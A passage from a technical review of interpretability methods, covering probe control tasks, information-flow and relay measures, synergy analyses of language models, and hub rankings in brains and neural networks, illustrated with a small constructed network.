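The result for the final layers is another clear case of decodable but unused information. The middle-layer result is harder to interpret. The patching in that example had to shift the answer only between 1 and 2, while the probes had to distinguish ten counts. The probes were also trained on only about 750 images, with 768-dimensional activity, so scarce data may explain some of their low accuracy. Patching also replaces everything in a token at once, so its effect might come from something other than the count. With three or four objects, patching moved the answer towards the source image but often failed to restore the full count, which fits Huang and Chang's view that the tokens hold only partial information about the count. All these results come from a single trained model.

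### Control tasks for probes

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself from almost any detailed activity. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a now-common check for this. Their control task for part-of-speech probes gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

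The test used ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe had 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units had almost the same accuracy on real parts of speech, 97.3%, but 92.8% on random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on real parts of speech. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy could also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

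Other researchers objected to the design of the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task, so the best control model just memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe scored 74.48% on a control task. Judged by selectivity, it would have been the worst probe tested, but the study's other evidence pointed the other way. The paper also questions the assumption behind the control, that random labels cannot match anything in the activity. If the activity identifies each word, a probe can look up any label for it.

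The constructed network has the same problem. Suppose the control gives random labels to the four combinations of r and s, two of each kind. A linear classifier on H learns every such labelling perfectly, because each combination has its own unit, so H's selectivity for the rule is zero. A classifier on R averages 67% on the control labels, for a selectivity of 33 percentage points. H scores badly because a weighted sum of its units can compute any labelling of the combinations, which is also why H is useful to O. A coordinating module that works like H would tend to have low selectivity, so an analyst should not exclude modules for that reason. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, says that low selectivity leaves it unclear whether the probe found relevant structure.

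*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would make patching succeed. Patching succeeded more often with states from earlier positions, so a probe could do well just by reading position. To test for this, one control gave every state at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which left position as informative as before but removed any other link between states and labels. All 50 main probes outperformed the second control. The average advantage was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

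### How modules format information

If a classifier can read the same variables from many modules, finding them in a module reveals little about what that module does. Ruff, Markman and colleagues (2025), in *Linking neural population formatting to function*, argue that how a module combines the variables is more informative. In two monkeys, they recorded from MT, a brain area important for seeing motion, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which has a role in decisions. The monkeys reported the direction of moving dots, while coloured parts of a ring indicated which reports would earn more or less juice.

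MT and the prefrontal area both carried the motion and reward information. In MT, the two varied along largely separate directions of activity, while in the prefrontal area the directions overlapped more. Ruff and colleagues then trained a recurrent network with two modules that reproduced these formats, and used it to predict the effects of stimulating each area. Stimulating MT should shift the monkey's choice to a point between the true motion direction and the stimulated neurons' preferred direction. Stimulating the prefrontal area should make the monkey choose one of those two directions, not a point between them. Electrical stimulation produced both patterns, and they persisted when the researchers weakened the visual motion.

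The two patterns are a striking success for the model, but they do not show that format is the cause. The model's modules also produced different outputs, and one fed the other, so format changed together with function and position. The effect of stimulating MT also depended on the task. In some sessions without the reward manipulation, it occasionally produced all-or-nothing choices too.

The method can also be used on artificial networks, but measuring the angle between two directions is not enough to distinguish the module that combines the inputs (H) from the pair that supplies them (R and S). The directions for r and s are at right angles both in H and in R and S together. Testing a rule classifier on a held-out combination of r and s does distinguish them, because the classifier succeeds on R and S but fails on H.

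### A checklist

Before interpreting a transfer score or a probe's accuracy, an analyst should check at least the following:

1. The chance level needs to match the data. Ito and colleagues used transfer scores to predict whether a participant would get most of a block right. Participants did so in 85% of blocks, so always guessing "yes" would be correct 85% of the time. The researchers adjusted their classifier for this, obtained 53.2%, and treat the result with caution. The number of tests matters too. With 360 modules there are 129,240 ordered pairs, and an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would produce about 6,500 false transfers if there were no real ones.

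2. The test should include conditions that played no part in the fitting, as well as new trials. In a network without noise, a new trial with an old input tests nothing. Performance on new conditions may also fail in stages. In the bracket networks, probes still ranked depth and distance roughly correctly on longer or deeper sequences, but their actual estimates were worse than guessing the mean.

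3. Modules should be the same size when the analyst compares them. Suppose each unit holds r plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 3. One unit gives 63% accuracy, nine units together give 84%, and 36 give 98%, although every unit is equally informative. Drawing equal numbers of units from each module, many times over, removes this advantage. It can also damage a code that depends on the whole module, so it is worth reporting the full-size scores as well.

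4. Nuisance variables should not predict the labels. If the stimulus matched the rule on 75% of trials, a classifier on S would read the rule with 75% accuracy, even though S holds only the stimulus. The analyst can balance the trials, or shuffle the labels within each value of the nuisance variable and compare the scores.

### The full sequence on a trained network

A brief literature search found no study that applies the whole sequence, from fitted maps to hub ranks, to a trained artificial network. *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses information theory to address the related question of which nodes do what.

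Ito and colleagues' 2022 model comes close, but its connections come from brain scans. Their 2017 simulation covers more of the steps on an artificial network, including a hub measure and transfer scores. However, that network had random weights and no task, so the simulation could test whether the method finds a highly connected group but not whether that group coordinates anything.

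## Measuring information flow and relay directly

A linear map cannot predict O from R and S, even though they determine it completely. Information-theoretic measures avoid this problem because they capture any statistical dependence between variables, whatever its form. Researchers have used them to define when a connection carries information about a task variable and when a neuron relays that information to the output. But these measures are much harder to estimate than regression weights.

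### Mutual and conditional information

The entropy of a variable M, h(M), measures the uncertainty about its value in bits:

h(M) = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m)

The rule r has two equally likely values, so its entropy is 1 bit. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes mutual information as the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing another. Conditional mutual information is the same reduction for someone who already knows a third variable, Z:

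I(M; X) = h(M) − h(M | X)

I(M; X | Z) = h(M | Z) − h(M | X, Z)

The modules of the constructed network hold the following information about the rule:

| Module | Bits about r | Bits about r given s |
|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 1 |
| S | 0 | 0 |
| H | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 |
| O | 0 | 1 |

O is equally likely to be +1 or −1 under either rule, so no decoder can read the rule r from O alone. An analyst who also knows the stimulus can multiply it by O to recover r exactly. Conditioning can also remove information, as with D, which holds 1 bit about r but adds nothing for someone who already knows R's activity.

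Ignoring the form of a relationship also has the disadvantage that mutual information can't detect the change of format that makes H useful to O. R and S together already hold 1 bit about the response r·s, and H holds the same bit.

### Defining flow about a message

Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, set out to define when a connection carries information about a particular variable, which they call the message. In their model, nodes send signals to one another at discrete time steps. Each node computes its outgoing signals from its incoming ones and may add its own random noise.

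They required any definition to satisfy one condition: if no connection carries information about the message at one time step, none may carry it later. Three natural definitions fail this condition. The counterexamples use XOR (⊕), which outputs 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. It is the same operation as r·s, with bits in place of signs.

Under the simplest definition, a connection carries information about a message M if its signal X has I(M; X) > 0. Suppose node A has both M and a random bit Z. It sends M ⊕ Z to node B, while another node sends Z to B. Each signal on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever M is, so neither connection carries information about M under this definition. But B can recover M by combining the signals, so the definition implies that the information disappears after A and reappears at B.

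Under a second definition, a signal also counts if it depends on M given one other signal. This handles the first counterexample but fails when the three signals are M ⊕ Z₁ ⊕ Z₂, Z₁, and Z₂, because no two of them reveal anything about M.

The third definition conditions on all the other signals at once. It fails if the network sends M ⊕ Z along two connections and Z along another two. Each signal then has a duplicate among the others, so it adds no information to them.

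Venkatesh and colleagues' final definition is that a connection carries information about M if there is some set of other signals at the same time step, possibly empty, for which

I(M; X | other signals in the set) > 0

The chain rule for mutual information explains why this works:

I(M; X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = I(M; X₁) + I(M; X₂ | X₁) + … + I(M; Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁)

If the signals together carry any information about M, at least one term on the right is positive, and every term has the form that the definition tests. So if no connection passes the test, the signals together are independent of M. The next signals depend only on these signals and fresh noise, so they are also independent of M.

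In the constructed network, O's signal carries 1 bit about the rule as long as S still holds the stimulus when O responds. If S has discarded the stimulus and no other signal preserves it, O's signal carries no information about the rule, even though flipping r would still flip O. The measured information therefore depends partly on what the rest of the network retains.

If S still holds the stimulus, its signal also counts as carrying information about the rule, because s and O together reveal r. Venkatesh and colleagues use the term "orphan" for a node like this, whose outgoing signals carry information about the message while its incoming signals do not. They argue that no measure based only on observation can avoid this, because M ⊕ Z and Z are statistically identical. Each is a random bit that reveals M only in combination with the other. An intervention can distinguish them, since flipping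 r in the constructed network changes O but not S.

### Paths from input to output

The main result about this definition is that if an output node's signals depend on the message, at least one unbroken path of information-carrying connections runs from the input nodes to that node. The proof is by contradiction. If there were no such path, we could draw a boundary between the inputs and the output that no information-carrying connection crosses. The first nodes beyond the boundary would receive nothing that depends on the message, so they would send nothing that depends on it. The same would be true of every later node, including the output, which contradicts the premise that the output's signals depend on the message.

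The theorem requires the output's signals, taken alone, to depend on the message. O alone holds 0 bits about r, so the theorem does not guarantee a path for the rule in the constructed network. If s is fixed at +1, O equals r and the guarantee applies. The analyst can instead treat the pair (r, s) as the message, which also recovers the route from S.

Venkatesh and colleagues find the paths by searching backwards from the output, following only connections that carry information, and keeping the routes that reach an input. With s fixed, the search goes from O to H to R. D holds 1 bit about the rule, but the search never reaches it because D sends nothing onward.

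Some of the paths the search finds don't matter to the response, though. Suppose D had a connection to O with a weight of 0.001. In a network without noise, 0.001·r reveals the rule as completely as r does, so this connection would carry 1 bit and D would join a path. Few weights in an ordinary trained network are exactly zero, so almost any unit that holds the variable could end up on a path. Measuring the amount of flow doesn't solve this, because the measure Venkatesh and colleagues suggest, the largest conditional information over all sets of other signals, would also be 1 bit here. They acknowledge that when two nodes send the same information, an intervention may be the only way to tell which one the receiver uses. *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (2021) compared the flow on connections with the effect of pruning them.

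Transfer entropy is an older measure of how much a source's past reduces uncertainty about a target's next state, beyond what the target's own past reveals. It does not track a particular message. If r and s change at every time step, R transfers 1 bit to H and 1 bit to D, but the measure does not show which transfer matters to the task.

### Relay information

Hintze and Adami approached the problem from the neurons instead of the connections. In *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, they divide a hidden layer into a set Y_R, which may relay information, and the remaining neurons, Y₀. The relay information is the information that the input class, the output and Y_R all share, given Y₀:

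I_R = I(X_in; X_out; Y_R | Y₀)

This is the same as

I_R = I(X_in; X_out | Y₀) − I(X_in; X_out | Y_R, Y₀)

The first term is the information the input class and the output still share once Y₀ is known. The second is the information they still share once the whole layer is known, which is zero if the layer fully determines the output.

Conditioning on Y₀ is meant to exclude neurons that only copy a relay. Suppose H and D form a hidden layer, the four combinations of r and s are the input classes, and O is the output. Then H relays 1 bit given D, and D relays 0 bits given H, which is correct.

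The same conditioning causes an error when the response depends on two neurons jointly. Suppose the layer consists of R and S instead. If S is in Y₀, then s alone leaves O completely uncertain and R resolves that uncertainty, so R relays the full bit by itself. Removing S from the relay set therefore doesn't reduce the measured information, yet ablating S leaves the response at zero on every trial. The formula treats the removed neuron's activity as known, whereas an ablation removes that activity from the network. The inputs to a coordinating module may well act jointly in this way, so the measure could miss one of them.

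The search for the relay set starts with every neuron in Y_R. Each step calculates how much information would remain after moving each neuron to Y₀, then moves the one with the smallest loss. For 20 neurons, this takes 210 calculations, while an exhaustive search would take more than a million. Hintze and Adami prove that, without redundancy, removing a group of neurons never loses less information than the smallest loss from removing a single neuron. The proof covers only one step at a time, so it does not guarantee that the search finds the best set of every size. If two neurons are duplicates, each seems dispensable until the other is removed, and the choice between them is arbitrary.

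Hintze and Adami tested the method on networks that recognised handwritten digits. One had a single hidden layer of 20 neurons and learned all ten digits together. As a positive control, they trained ten small networks, each with two hidden neurons, to detect one digit each. They then joined these into a composite network without further training, so they knew which pair of hidden neurons served each digit.

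The method found the correct pairs, apart from some noise. In the composite network, one neuron from another pair also seemed to relay information about the digit 1, but removing it from the full set lost no information. Hintze and Adami checked every possible subset of the 20 neurons, and fewer than 0.9% had more information than the one the search found.

The network trained on all ten digits had no clear modules. Information about each digit was spread across many neurons, and any modules would have overlapped heavily. Many neurons that relayed information were not individually essential, which suggests that others held the same information. But the analysis considered only sets of whole neurons in one small layer. The neurons used the tanh function, and Saha and colleagues later found separable subspaces in tanh networks whose individual units looked mixed. The digit network may therefore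 have had modules that this method could not find.

Hintze and Adami tested whether the relay sets mattered by setting the neurons in them to zero and measuring the loss of accuracy. Larger sets relay more information and also do more damage when removed, so their regression of damage on relay information included set size. They report that relay information explained at least 75% of the variance in damage in the composite network and at least 45% in the ordinary network, which was trained on all digits. Some of that variance may be due to set size, although relay information had the stronger influence. The result supports a link between relay information and function, but the link is weaker in the ordinary network.

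*Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (2026) also searches for a small set of hidden neurons, but without labels. It looks for the set that best preserves the distinctions between inputs in the layer's activity. This is useful for compressing a layer, but a neuron can preserve a distinction that doesn't affect the output.

### Estimating information from activity

In a network without noise, precise measurements can make every layer look equally informative. If no two images of digits produce exactly the same activity in a layer, that activity identifies the image and therefore the digit. Every layer then holds log₂ 10 (about 3.32) bits of information about which of the ten digits is present, even if its weights are random. Analysts usually avoid this by sorting activity into a few bins, but the result then depends on how they choose the bins.

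Hintze and Adami had previously split each neuron's activity at its median. For this study they switched to k-means clustering, which groups nearby values, because a median split puts half the trials in each bin. An H unit is on in a quarter of trials, so its on/off state has an entropy of 0.81 bits. If the unit were slightly noisy, k-means with two clusters would still separate on from off and keep all 0.81 bits. A median split would put a third of the "off" trials in the same bin as the "on" trials and keep only 0.31 bits.

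Limited data also biases the estimates. Twenty binary neurons have 1,048,576 possible patterns. If they switched on and off at random, about 94% of 60,000 images would have a unique pattern. Each of those patterns would seem to identify a digit perfectly, so a simple estimate would be nearly 3.3 bits even though the true value was zero.

Hintze and Adami give a rule of thumb for the bias in an entropy estimate:

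bias ≈ (M − 1) / (2N ln 2)

where M is the number of patterns and N the number of samples. If the patterns were all in use, the bias would be about 12.6 bits. The measured entropy of the hidden layer was only 3.319 bits, equivalent to about ten equally likely patterns, which would give a bias of about 0.0001 bits. This is reassuring for a layer that has settled into roughly one pattern per digit, but a layer with more varied activity would not have the same protection. Shuffling the labels and repeating the estimate is a useful check, because any information that remains must come from bias.

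Another obstacle is that testing Venkatesh and colleagues' definition exactly may require checking every possible conditioning set. If six modules each connect to every module, including themselves, there are 36 connections and about 69 billion subsets of them. Brain circuits can be sparse enough to reduce this number greatly. For example, Venkatesh and colleagues cite an 11-node reward network with 17 of 121 possible connections. Ordinary layers in artificial networks are much denser.

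As with transfer scores, running many tests produces false positives, and here a connection counts as carrying information if it passes with just one set. A stricter threshold reduces false positives but makes real flow harder to detect.

The search for relay sets avoids testing most subsets of neurons. It took about 30 seconds for 20 neurons, compared with about 24 hours for an exhaustive search, and Hintze and Adami estimate that it could handle 1,000 neurons in a day. That estimate covers only computing time, and a layer of 1,000 neurons with varied activity could still need far more data than anyone could collect.

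### Pairwise synergy in language models

Recent work on larger models often limits the calculation to pairs of components. It uses partial information decomposition, which divides the information two sources carry about a target into three parts: redundant (available from either source), unique (available from only one) and synergistic (available only from both together). In the constructed network, R and D hold 1 redundant bit about the rule, while O and S hold 1 synergistic bit.

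This decomposition clarifies what a positive conditional information means. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, give the relationship

I(A; X | Y) = unique information in X + synergistic information in X and Y

where A is the target. A connection can therefore pass Venkatesh and colleagues' test because its signal has something the others lack, or because it reveals something only in combination with them. Halder and colleagues apply the decomposition to the written reasoning steps of language models, where it helps to detect repetition, and not to the models' internal modules.

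Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied a time-series version of information decomposition to attention heads and experts. They had a model generate 100 tokens in response to each prompt and recorded the length of each component's activity vector at every token. For every pair of components, they measured how much information about the pair's future was redundant or synergistic. They averaged the results over pairs to rank the components from most redundant to most synergistic. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) explains that they used pairs because decomposing the information in all the components at once is intractable.

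The middle layers were the most synergistic in models from four families. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

It is less clear that synergy here means combining information for a task. The method uses only the length of each activity vector and discards its direction, which may encode the task variable. Every module in the constructed network has an activity vector of length 1 on every trial, so this method would find no information in any of them, including H. The target is also the two components' own future, so a high score need not involve any variable that matters to the task.

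The definition of redundancy also matters. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used minimum mutual information, which defines redundancy as the smaller of the two sources' individual contributions. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same definition to distinguish information that individual attention and feed-forward outputs provide from information that requires several outputs together.

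Suppose the target is the pair (r, s) and the sources are R and S. Each source holds 1 bit about the target, so this definition gives 1 redundant bit, no unique information and 1 synergistic bit. But R and S are independent and hold different variables, so the definition Halder and colleagues use, which gives 1 unique bit to each source and no synergy, describes them more sensibly. Two attention heads that each predict only their own future resemble R and S, so the first definition may make them appear synergistic even if they never interact.

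Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also found that ablating components in order of synergy changed the models' output more than ablating them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the attention heads reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random heads or to the most redundant ones. These results are good evidence that the ranking finds important components, but weaker evidence that synergy makes them important. The most synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, and damage to those layers may be more harmful for other reasons. Comparing these heads with random heads from the same layers would help separate the two explanations.

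## Ranking modules as hubs

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ranked components by synergy, but most hub rankings are based on how many links a module has to other modules, how strong those links are, and where they lead. Any errors in the links therefore affect the ranking.

### The measures

In these formulas, wⱼᵢ is the connection from module i to module j. It can be a weight, the R² of a fitted map, or 1 for a link and 0 for no link.

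In-strength and out-strength add up the connections a module receives and sends:

in-strengthᵢ = Σⱼ |wᵢⱼ|

out-strengthᵢ = Σⱼ |wⱼᵢ|

A module has high in-strength if it receives many links or a few strong ones, and high out-strength if it sends many links or a few strong ones. If every link has weight 1, the two measures are in-degree and out-degree.

The participation coefficient measures how evenly a module's links are spread over communities, which are groups of modules that connect more strongly to one another than to the rest:

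Pᵢ = 1 − Σ_c (kᵢ(c) / kᵢ)²

Here kᵢ is the total of module i's links and kᵢ(c) is the part that leads to community c. The score is 0 if all the links lead to one community, and high if they reach many communities evenly. It ignores the overall strength of the links, so a module with two weak links to different communities scores ½, the same as a module with two strong ones. It also depends on the number of links, because a module with only two cannot score above ½.

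Researchers therefore often pair it with within-module degree. The name comes from brain research, where "module" usually means what is here called a community:

zᵢ = (kᵢ(own) − mean) / standard deviation

kᵢ(own) is the total of i's links inside its own community, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the modules in that community. A high value means that the module is unusually well connected to its own group.

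Betweenness measures how often a module lies on the shortest path between two others:

Bᵢ = Σ nₐᵦ(i) / nₐᵦ

nₐᵦ is the number of shortest paths from module a to module b, nₐᵦ(i) is the number of those that pass through i, and the sum covers all pairs that exclude i. A high value suggests that the module is a bottleneck. But signals in a trained network travel along every path, not only the shortest. If each layer has a direct link to every later layer, no shortest path passes through a layer in between, and every layer scores zero.

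The last two measures are counts based on decoding. The first is the number of significant information transfers that a module sends or receives, counting each task variable and each partner module separately. If a module sends many, its activity could supply many variables to other modules in the codes those modules use. The second is the number of task variables that a classifier can decode from the module with above-chance accuracy.

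### Hub scores in the constructed network

The table treats each module as its own community. Within-module degree then has no value, because no module has any links inside its community.

| Module | True links sent / received | Participation, true links | Participation, fitted links | Betweenness, true links | Transfers sent / received | Variables decodable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 / 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 2 / 2 | 1 |
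| S | 1 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 |
| H | 1 / 2 | ⅔ | ¾ | 2 | 4 / 4 | 3 |
| D | 0 / 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 2 / 2 | 1 |
| O | 0 / 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 |

With the true links, H is connected to three modules, so its participation coefficient is 1 − 3 × (⅓)² = ⅔. R scores ½, and D scores 0 because its only link is to R. Pairwise fitted maps add a false link between D and H, which raises H's score to ¾ and D's to ½. D then looks as central as R, although D sends nothing.

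The transfer counts have the same false link and also don't show which way the links run. There are ten transfers but four true links, and every module appears to send as much as it receives. Weighting the fitted links by R² makes the directions worse. R then has an in-strength of 2 despite having no inputs, which is higher than the 4/3 for H, which has two inputs.

Direction matters because modules with similar totals can have different roles. A broadcaster sends to many modules and receives from few, and a receiver does the opposite. A relay passes on what it receives, while an integrator combines its inputs into information that no single input carries. In the constructed network, R is a broadcaster, D and O are receivers, and H is an integrator.

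In-strength and out-strength can separate broadcasters from receivers if the link directions are right, but no link measure can distinguish a relay from an integrator. For example, if H had only two units, which copied r and s, its links, participation coefficient and betweenness would be unchanged. But a linear classifier could read only two variables from H instead of three, and O could no longer obtain the response from a weighted sum. Counting decodable variables reveals this difference only if the analyst includes the product r·s.

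### What hub scores predict in the brain

Neuroscientists have tested whether brain regions with high hub scores behave as if they combine information. *The modular and integrative functional architecture of the human brain* (Bertolero, Yeo and D'Esposito, 2015) sorts regions into four types. Connector hubs score high on both the participation coefficient and within-module degree, satellite connectors only on the participation coefficient, provincial hubs only on within-module degree, and peripheral nodes on neither.

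The researchers calculated the scores from resting scans of 24 people. They then looked up how often each region was active in 9,208 published experiments on 77 kinds of task, and used a statistical model to estimate how many cognitive functions each task involved. Both kinds of connector were more active in tasks that involved more functions, but provincial hubs and peripheral nodes were not. The pattern held for five ways of dividing the brain into regions.

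We would expect this if connectors combine or coordinate the work of other communities. The hub scores and the task activity came from different people, so the result is not circular. But Bertolero and colleagues note that connectors tend to lie where several communities are physically close. A recording from such a place may partly mix its neighbours' signals, which would make the region look both widely connected and active in many tasks.

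A more direct check compares hub rank with decodability. Schultz, Ito and Cole (2021) made this comparison for 360 regions in 100 people in *The human brain's intrinsic network architecture is organized to represent diverse cognitive task information*. They used the design with 64 tasks and 12 rules from Ito and colleagues' work on information transfer. For each region, they counted how many of the four logic, four sensory and four motor rules had a detectable activity pattern, then averaged the three counts. Their hub measure was the region's average resting correlation with regions outside its own network.

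The two measures had a moderate rank correlation of 0.39, so better-connected regions tended to represent more kinds of rule. Hub rank accounts for about 15% of the variation in the rule ranking. Regions that were active in more of the 64 tasks also represented more rules, with a correlation of 0.38. Signal quality could be a common cause of both results, because a region with a cleaner signal would show stronger correlations, more significant activity and more detectable rules. Schultz and colleagues report the two correlations separately, which does not rule this out.

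They also adapted activity flow mapping to predict each region's profile of information across the 12 rules from the other regions' profiles. Predicted and actual profiles had an average correlation of 0.42, and the prediction was better than chance, defined as a correlation of zero, in every region. But predicting an average profile might also do better than that.

Other hub measures track how connections change between tasks. *Multi-task connectivity reveals flexible hubs for adaptive task control* (Cole, Reynolds et al., 2013) proposed that the frontoparietal network can serve many tasks because it contains "flexible hubs", regions that rapidly update their connections across the brain. *Flexible Coordinator and Switcher Hubs for Adaptive Task Control* (Cocuzza, Ito et al., 2020) describes the frontoparietal network as a coordinator that manages changes between tasks, and the cingulo-opercular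 network as a switcher, whose regions join other systems to lend them processing resources.

Changing correlations are not enough to justify these names. When the rule changes in the constructed network, the fitted connections among S, H and O all change. R causes the change but has no fitted connections under either rule, so it cannot score as a flexible hub. The measure finds the modules that a switch affects, which may not include the module that triggers the switch.

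*A mechanistic model of connector hubs, modularity, and cognition* (Bertolero, Yeo and colleagues, 2018) tested whether hub structure predicts how well people perform. Using data from 476 people, the researchers measured how closely each person's hub scores and connections matched the pattern associated with good performance in everyone else. A small neural network predicted performance from these measures and the modularity of the person's brain network, and its predictions were significant in all four tasks. Modularity alone had a correlation of 0.30 with performance in the working memory task and at most 0.11 in the other three, so most of the predictive power must have come from the other measures.

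The researchers propose that connector hubs tune their neighbours' connections, keeping communities separate while letting information pass between them. The data are consistent with this, but the predictors included local hubs as well as connectors. Differences between people also cannot show whether connectors cause the modularity or only accompany it.

### Hubs in artificial networks

Training can produce a hub that nobody designed. *Learning Hierarchical Information Flow with Recurrent Neural Modules* (Hafner, Irpan and colleagues, 2017) gives an early example, using networks of recurrent modules that communicate through a shared list of numbers called the centre. At each time step, every module writes its features to the centre, and at the next step each module reads a weighted combination of everything there. Training sets the reading weights, so large weights indicate which modules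 a given module draws on.

In a four-module network trained to predict the next character in Wikipedia text, the second module learned to read from the other three, combine their features, and distribute the result through the input module. In networks with more than four modules, the most common pattern was for a single module to read from all the others. Hafner and colleagues suggest that this shares information more efficiently than connecting every pair of modules.

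The reader has the connections of an integrator, but those connections are the only evidence that it acts as one. The researchers inferred the links by eye from images of the weights, and they did not report removing the reader to test its effect. A large reading weight may also matter little if the feature it applies to hardly varies. Link measures can also mislead. If an analyst counted the centre as a module, it would rank first on almost any of them because all communication passes through it, yet it only stores what the modules write.

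*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) gives a much larger ranking for Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov used sparse autoencoders to describe each layer's activity with 4,608 features. He chose 30 features in each of four layers, ablated them one at a time in 200 cells, and measured the change in every feature in later layers. He counted a link if the average change was more than half a standard deviation and over 70% of cells changed in the same direction.

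Links found this way are causal, so a dead end such as D would score zero. The top feature, which represents organisation of the Golgi apparatus (a part of the cell that processes proteins), affected 8,028 of the 78,336 features in later layers, about 10%. Its influence is broad but not necessarily strong, because the effect size depends on how consistent a change is across cells. A tiny change that is nearly identical in every cell counts as a large effect. The study reports 52,116 links overall, but its figures for the four source layers add up to 164,872.

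The top hubs depended on how the features were extracted. Kendiukhov repeated the analysis on the same model and cells, but with autoencoders trained on several tissues as well as the original cell line. The top hub was then a feature representing histone modification, a chemical change to the proteins that package DNA. These autoencoders covered only four layers, so the link counts in the two analyses are not comparable. Still, the change of hub is another example of how rankings depend on the way the analyst divides the network.

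The choice of source features also affects the ranking, and the first study traced only features with rich biological annotations. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) traced all 4,065 active features in layer 5. The median feature had 284 links, but 72 had more than 1,000 and the top one had 2,138. Eight of the top 20 had no annotation, so a search limited to annotated features would have missed them, a problem Kendiukhov calls annotation bias. But about 46% of all the features had no annotation, so unannotated features were not especially common among the hubs. A random sample of 30 features would almost certainly have missed most of the top 20 too.

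Counting links by ablating one module at a time also counts shared effects more than once. When Kendiukhov ablated three features from the same biological pathway together, the combined effect was on average about 59% of the sum of their separate effects. Two modules may therefore rank as hubs because of largely the same effects. One way to divide the credit is to use Shapley values, which average a module's contribution over many combinations of ablations.

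Ranking hubs by how often features are active together, without any ablation, would take much less compute, but Kendiukhov's comparison of the two methods is no evidence that their rankings agree. He reports that 91% to 95% of the features affected by ablation also had co-activation links from the same source layer, and takes this as validation of both methods. But co-activation linked the source layers to 89%, 95% and 91% of all the features in the three target layers he compared, so features picked at random would have overlapped almost as much.

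### How false hubs arise

Larger modules tend to score higher just because they have more units. Suppose we replace each H unit in the constructed network with two identical copies and halve their weights to O, so that the network's response stays the same. If we measure strength by summing the absolute weights between units, R's out-strength rises from 3 to 5 and overtakes H's, which stays at 4. If we average the weights instead, the strength from R to H stays the same, but the strength from H to O halves. The R² of the fitted maps doesn't change in either direction, so it is a safer choice here.

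Size also affects how groups of modules rank. When Schultz and colleagues compared brain networks as sources of predictions, they randomly reassigned regions to networks while keeping each network's size the same. A network then had to predict better than a random set with the same number of regions.

A ranking can miss an important module if its activity varies less than that of other modules. If the rule is +1 on 90% of trials, R explains only about 15% of the variance in H and S explains about 69%, compared with a third each when the trials are balanced. Flipping the rule still reverses the response on every trial. A module that signals the current task may well change less often than modules that hold stimuli, so a ranking based on ordinary inputs could systematically place it too low. Balancing the trials removes the problem in this example. A ranking can also place a module too high,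 because a module can rank high on its weights alone even if its activity barely varies.

Many studies keep only the strongest links, and the cut-off can determine which module is the hub. If we measure each link in the constructed network by the average absolute correlation between units, the link between R and D has a strength of 1, and H's four links, one of them false, each have a strength of 0.58. Keeping the strongest 10% of the ten possible pairs of modules leaves only the link between R and D, so H has no links. Keeping the strongest 50% leaves all five links, and H has the most. Bertolero and colleagues sensibly repeated their analysis with cut-offs from 5% to 20%.

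Position in depth has a large effect in networks without recurrence, because an early module has more later modules to influence. The figures from the first Geneformer study show how much the comparison depends on this:

| Layer of the ablated features | Later layers | Later features affected, on average | Average per later layer | Affected in the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 2,459 | 145 | about 200 |
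| 5 | 12 | 1,389 | 116 | 191 |
| 11 | 6 | 1,033 | 172 | 223 |
| 15 | 2 | 615 | 307 | 279 |

Features in layer 0 are the main broadcasters by total number of links, but those in layer 15 have about twice as many links per later layer. This average favours late features, because effects usually weaken with distance and late features have only nearby targets. The last column compares all four at a distance of one layer, and layer 15 still comes first, by a smaller margin.

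Counts of links received are biased the other way, toward later layers, because a feature can receive links only from ablated features in earlier layers. Features in layer 16 come after all 120 ablated features, while those in layers 1 to 5 come after only 30, and no feature before layer 16 could have received more than 90 links. The five features that received the most links were all in layer 16, with 88 to 93 each. Kendiukhov suggests that this layer integrates information from across the model, but its position may also explain the high counts. Dividing each count by the number of possible sources corrects for the bias, but a feature that responds to many sources may not combine them in a way the task depends on.

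The same correction changes comparisons between models. In scGPT, a smaller single-cell model, the top feature affected 6,494 later features. That is fewer than the 8,028 in Geneformer, but about 45% of the features in scGPT's later layers, compared with 10% in Geneformer.

### Reporting the uncertainty of a rank
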